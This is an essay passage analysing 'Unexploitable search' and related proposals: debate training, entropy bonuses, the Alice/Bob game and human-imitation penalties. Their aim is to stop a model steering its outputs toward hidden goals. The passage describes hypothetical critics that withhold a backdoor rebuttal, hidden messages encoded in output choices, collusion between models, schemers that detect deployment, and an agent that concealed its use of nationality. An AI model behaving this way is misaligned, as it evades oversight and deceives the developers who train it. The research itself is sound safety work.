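where ε is the tolerance and the averages are over tasks drawn from μ. In the file-server illustration, R is 1 for all three rebuttals, and S is 1 for the two that leave out the backdoor and 0 for the one that names it. The steering critic gets an average S of 1 and the uniform critic gets 2/3. Hilton and colleagues want a training game whose approximate equilibria preserve R but prevent the agent from optimising S, even though nobody knows what S is.

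Hilton and colleagues also give an information-theoretic version that doesn't use S. The agent has some extra bits z, unrelated to the task, and tries to encode them in its choice of output y. The aim is to keep the capacity of the channel from z to y low. A choice among three winning rebuttals can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so ten debates could carry any one of 59,049 messages. They argue that an agent with no such channel would struggle to optimise any hidden reward.

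Counting how often a critic makes each rebuttal would not reveal a message hidden in its choices. If the message is encrypted, its digits look random, so a critic that uses them to choose among three flaws will name each about a third of the time. Preventing this requires the critic to choose at random, with the same probabilities whatever the message is.

### Whether the original example was sandbagging

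The main example in *Unexploitable search* is a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Its advice is sound but systematically leaves out problems that the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is sandbagging, because developers comparing two pieces of advice would give a higher score to the one that mentioned the overlooked problem, provided they could recognise the problem once they read about it. In a footnote, the post now distinguishes its example from sandbagging on the grounds that the reward is still high, and refers readers to this discussion.

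The commenter seems right about that example. The same argument applies to the file server, where a judge that scored rebuttals by the seriousness of the flaw would reward a critic more for pointing out a backdoor than a crash. The steering critic would then earn less reward by avoiding the backdoor, so it would be sandbagging after all.

The commenter sees the central case as an output that does well on everything people can check but also does subtle harm, such as working code with an added vulnerability. Debate can turn this into an exploration-hacking problem. Once a critic can win by pointing out the vulnerability, the vulnerable code no longer gets as much reward as clean code, and the remaining worry is that the critic will withhold the rebuttal. This works only if people can recognise the vulnerability when a critic explains it, and if critics get more reward for pointing out real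 problems than for inventing false ones. Some harms may be too subtle for people to recognise even with the best possible explanation.

One author replied that two differences remain. The first is that a model may easily find a harmful output even when nobody can easily find an argument that explains the harm. Random choice could still help then, because it makes the harmful output less likely without anyone having to explain the harm.

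The second concerns harm that builds up over several steps. Each step looks innocent, so a reviewer who sees one at a time might never notice the plan. Suppose the plan requires four particular choices, each from three equally good options. A model steering toward the plan completes it every time, while independent random choices complete it with probability 1/81.

Hilton and colleagues note the overlap with MONA, a method that discourages multi-step plans by rewarding each step for its immediate merits. *Optimization around Control*, a talk about MONA, describes a loan-reviewing agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent learned to use applicants' nationality and hide it, although its reward discouraged this.

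### Why more varied text is not enough

One obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs, so a critic can earn it by varying its wording instead of its choice of rebuttal. The entropy of a uniform choice among n outputs is log₂ n bits. Suppose the critic can word each of its three rebuttals in 1,000 ways. A steering critic that chooses evenly among all 2,000 wordings of the two harmless rebuttals has an entropy of 11.0 bits. A critic that chooses evenly among all three rebuttals but always words each one the same way has an entropy of only 1.6 bits, so the bonus strongly favours the steering critic.

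Hilton and colleagues note that a model writing code can raise its entropy by varying variable names. They accept that a policy that fully maximised entropy among the best outputs would solve the problem, as would the optimum for GFlowNets, methods that train a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. But they expect that finding these optima is intractable in most cases, and a policy that falls short of the optimum can gain entropy without becoming safer.

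Even an optimal critic trained with an entropy bonus on text might rarely name the backdoor. If there were ten ways to describe the backdoor and 1,000 ways to describe each of the other two flaws, a critic choosing uniformly among texts would name the backdoor in about 0.5% of debates. The choice among flaws is what matters, and the bonus doesn't measure it.

A second remedy comes from theoretical computer science. A hash function turns a text into a string of bits that looks random. Developers could pick a random hash function that gives k bits and accept only outputs for which every bit is zero, which is about one output in 2^k. The hash function, rather than the model, would then determine most of the choice. With 3,000 possible rebuttals and k = 11, only one or two would usually qualify. Developers could also raise k until the reward dropped to estimate how many equally good outputs the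 task allows.

However, the model has to find an output that qualifies, which takes about 2,000 attempts on average when k is 11 and about 10^301 when k is 1,000. Hilton and colleagues think k might have to be in the thousands for real programs, because a model can vary the whitespace, comments and variable names across hundreds of lines.

### The game between Alice and Bob

Hilton and colleagues propose a zero-sum game instead, an idea they credit to David "Davidad" Dalrymple. Alice is the model whose outputs the developers want to use, and Bob is a second model that tries to exploit any pattern in Alice's choices. For each task:

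1. Bob chooses a classifier E, which labels some outputs "evil", and hides it from Alice.
2. Alice chooses an output.
3. If E does not label the output evil, Alice wins.
4. If E does label it evil, Bob must produce another output that scores about as well and that E does not label evil. Bob wins by succeeding, and otherwise Alice wins.

The last step keeps Bob from labelling everything evil. The label need not refer to harm. If Alice keeps making the same choice, Bob can label that choice evil, offer an alternative and win. The game therefore penalises Alice for steering towards a hidden goal even if Bob doesn't know what the goal is.

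The first, modest target is for Alice to give a bad output at most half of the time. Even this requires an assumption about the task. Hilton and colleagues assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar known reward, which they call the "symmetric solutions assumption". This would hold if every bad output were a good one with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering the reward much.

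Suppose the critic also has to recommend a repair for the file server and has four possible outputs. Repairs P and Q are sound. P′ and Q′ are the same repairs with a hidden security hole, and the judge rates all four equally. The table gives Bob's best reply to several ways of choosing among them.

| How Alice chooses | The one repair that Bob accepts | Alice's chance of winning | Share of repairs with a hole |
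|---|---|---|---|
| Always P′ | Any other | 0% | 100% |
| P′ 70% of the time, the others 10% each | Any of the others | 10% | 80% |
| All four equally often | Any one | 25% | 50% |
| P and Q equally often | P′ or Q′ | 0% | 0% |

The equilibrium is the row with equal choices. If Alice gave any repair a probability below 25%, Bob could accept only that one and label the rest evil. If Bob accepted any repair more than 25% of the time, Alice could always choose it. In general, when both players have unlimited computing power and outputs earn either 0 or 1, Bob accepts one of the high-reward outputs at random and Alice chooses uniformly among them. (The formula in *Unexploitable search* could also mean that Bob labels just one output evil, but the proof sketch makes sense only if Bob accepts just one. Against a uniform Alice, labelling one repair evil would win Bob a quarter of the games, and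 accepting one wins three quarters.)

In this example, half of Alice's repairs are sound, as the target requires. But the symmetric solutions assumption as stated doesn't guarantee this. If P were the only sound repair and there were three flawed versions of it, every bad repair would still have a good one nearby, yet a uniform choice would give a bad repair 75% of the time. To rule this out, the assumption would have to match each bad output with a different good one. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet formally defined "near".

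The game also does little to prevent secret messages. Bob can't predict an encrypted message, so a choice determined by one looks as random to him as a fair draw. Hilton and colleagues set the information-theoretic version aside when they introduce the game.

### Limiting Bob to short prompts

With unlimited computing power, the game ends up at the same uniform choice as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so by itself it gains nothing. Hilton and colleagues hope to get most of the benefit more cheaply by giving Bob fewer classifiers to choose from. One way is to let Bob write only a short prompt e, and to label an output evil if the prompt makes it less likely:

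P(y | x, e) < P(y | x).

These probabilities could come from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. For the three-flaw file server, Bob might write "mention passwords". A rebuttal about the crash would then become less likely and count as evil, while a rebuttal about the backdoor would become more likely and pass. Rewording the rebuttal about the crash wouldn't help Alice, because it would still be about the crash. The game also ignores variety that comes from arbitrarily renaming a program's variables, because no short prompt describes such a renaming.

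Training might converge far faster if short prompts can describe everything relevant to safety. Hilton and colleagues estimate an exponential speed-up over entropy penalties if the necessary prompt length grows only logarithmically with output length. A 1,000-word program, for example, could need a prompt of about ten words. The players also don't need to talk to each other, which avoids the difficulty of training on long exchanges.

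All of this depends on whether short prompts can describe the harm. "Contains a secret password" is a short description, but a security hole that spans three components might not have one, and Bob would then have no classifier that singled it out.

### The penalty for always being good

In the last row of the table of repairs, an Alice that recommends only sound repairs loses every game, because Bob can accept only a repair with a hole. Ryan Greenblatt raised this serious problem in the comments. If Bob has a classifier for evil outputs, he can also use its opposite, and he has an incentive to do so if Alice is always good. The game would then push a perfectly honest model towards doing harm about half of the time. Greenblatt could not see how to get from there to almost no harm, and wrote that the proposal "feels sunk to me".

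Limiting Bob's classifiers can make this worse. Suppose 1,000 repairs would satisfy the judge, and ten of them contain a hole. If Bob can accept any single repair, Alice chooses uniformly in equilibrium, so 1% of her repairs have a hole. Suppose instead that Bob has only two classifiers, one that accepts repairs with a hole and one that accepts repairs without. If Alice recommends a repair with a hole with probability h, Bob accepts whichever kind is less common, so Alice wins with probability h or 1 − h, whichever is smaller. Alice does best at h = 1/2, so limiting Bob to the one distinction the developers care about raises the share of repairs with a hole from 1% to 50%.

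One author replied that if a model chose outputs in proportion to their reward, almost all of the chosen outputs would probably be good, so "always be nice" would be close to the equilibrium. Greenblatt answered that this argument relies on the maximum-entropy optimum that the small set of classifiers was meant to replace.

The author then gave a different argument. Most prompts Bob could write have nothing to do with safety. Against an honest Alice, Bob would mostly target harmless habits, such as never drawing on a particular paper. Against an Alice with a hidden goal, Bob would pick prompts that accept few of the outputs that serve that goal. The author also thought evil classifiers were not symmetrical with their opposites, because an output that satisfied many evil classifiers at once would be visibly bad and lose reward. If so, Alice could not serve any one hidden goal very often, and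 would have trouble serving the same goal across tasks.

In the same reply, the author distinguished three things developers might want. The easiest is for Alice to keep using the full range of reasonable outputs. A harder one is for Alice's bad outputs not to serve the same hidden goal. The hardest is for bad outputs of every kind to be rare. The author conceded that this last goal needs a very strong assumption, which probably fails if the bad outputs are backdoors in code and the classifiers are prompts.

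That concession limits the game to low-stakes settings, where scattered, unrelated harms are tolerable. The steering critic may be such a case, since one debate that omits the backdoor does little damage if another soon reveals it.

### Staying close to what people would write

Greenblatt preferred to keep the model close to human behaviour. Under this proposal, a person takes over partway through an AI's output and continues it as effectively and safely as possible. Developers train a model to imitate these continuations, then penalise the AI under training for departing from them. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence,

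D = Σ π(y) log₂ (π(y) / h(y)),

where π(y) is the AI's probability of an output and h(y) is the human probability.

This penalty discourages a bad output much more strongly than an omission. If people would write a particular flawed repair only once in a million attempts, a critic that always recommended it would have a divergence of about 20 bits. A critic that imitates people perfectly except that it never names the backdoor has a divergence of −log₂(1 − q), where q is the probability that people would name it. This is 1 bit if q is 50%, but only 0.0145 bits if q is 1%. The penalty is therefore weakest for omitting the rebuttals that people would rarely think of.

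Greenblatt was wary of using a base model as the reference model, since it might itself be scheming, and if it wasn't, it might be much less capable than people.

Imitating people isn't entirely safe either. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, describes how a scheming model trained on complete human answers might imitate them faithfully during training but not in deployment. Halfway through an answer of its own, it could notice that it had made a mistake no person would make, infer that it was no longer in training, and finish the answer however it liked.

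The proposed fix is to sample an answer from the AI, cut it into chunks, and have people write the next chunk after each cut. Training then includes many texts that begin with AI writing and continue with human writing, so the AI can't treat its own mistakes as a sign that nobody will correct it. The write-up suggests chunks of about 200 words, with a guessed cost of less than ten times that of collecting complete human answers. When developers use the imitator to penalise another model, the text is more obviously not human, so the chunks may have to be much shorter, which would raise the cost. A note added after a reader's comment describes the method as very close to DAgger, an established technique for training a model to imitate an expert.

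The author who discussed this with Greenblatt first assumed that the penalty would have the same weakness as an entropy bonus on text, but dropped this assumption after reading the details. The author still objected that human ability would limit the method and that it would need a continuing supply of human writing. They didn't want to assume that people could provide this for a system doing AI research at or above human level. If sufficiently capable people were cheap to hire, the author could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method, depending on how many demonstrations it needed and how quickly it removed the model's initial bad habits.

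Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) raise a more general objection to this kind of penalty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They argue that staying close to a model that imitates a trusted person does not guarantee staying close to that person. In unfamiliar situations, a Bayesian imitator allows for actions that the person would almost never take, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Collecting human continuations of the AI's own partial outputs should make unfamiliar situations less common, but reinforcement learning can keep leading the AI into new ones.

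### A rebuttal the critic never makes

A more basic limitation of the game in debate training is that GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce when the critic, playing Alice, almost never names the backdoor. Bob's best reply to such a critic is to accept only the rebuttal that names it, so Alice loses nearly every game.

The game can lead a critic to randomize among rebuttals it already sometimes uses, but it doesn't make the critic produce a rebuttal it withholds.

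Bob could supply the missing rebuttal, since Bob can win only by producing an alternative that the classifier accepts. Developers could then train Alice on it. But Hilton and colleagues warn that if Alice and Bob share misaligned goals, they might collude to exploration hack. If the critic splits its choices between the crash and the capital letters, a colluding Bob could accept just one of those two and win half of the games. Bob would win all of them by accepting only the rebuttal about the backdoor. Bob would therefore give up reward by colluding, so developers would need an exploration guarantee for Bob as well.

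Developers would therefore first have to get the critic to name backdoors at least occasionally. They could perhaps use planted flaws, or the human examples and mixed groups of models that Redwood Research suggests. Random choice among rebuttals could then keep the critic from passing over backdoors whenever naming a harmless flaw would also win.

The steering critic is hypothetical, and *Unexploitable search* reports no experiments. Its one illustration of expected results uses invented data. When a reader asked how close the method was to restraining a mildly superhuman system, an author answered that it was hard to say how much research remained. As a test, the author proposed training a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then training it further on the game to see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal within a reasonable number of steps.

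A similar test for debate could use a critic trained to name any flaw except a backdoor. Researchers could start some training runs with a critic that still names the backdoor once in a hundred debates, and others with one that names it once in a million. If debate training got the critic to name the backdoor again only in the first set of runs, the second set would need another source of rebuttals.
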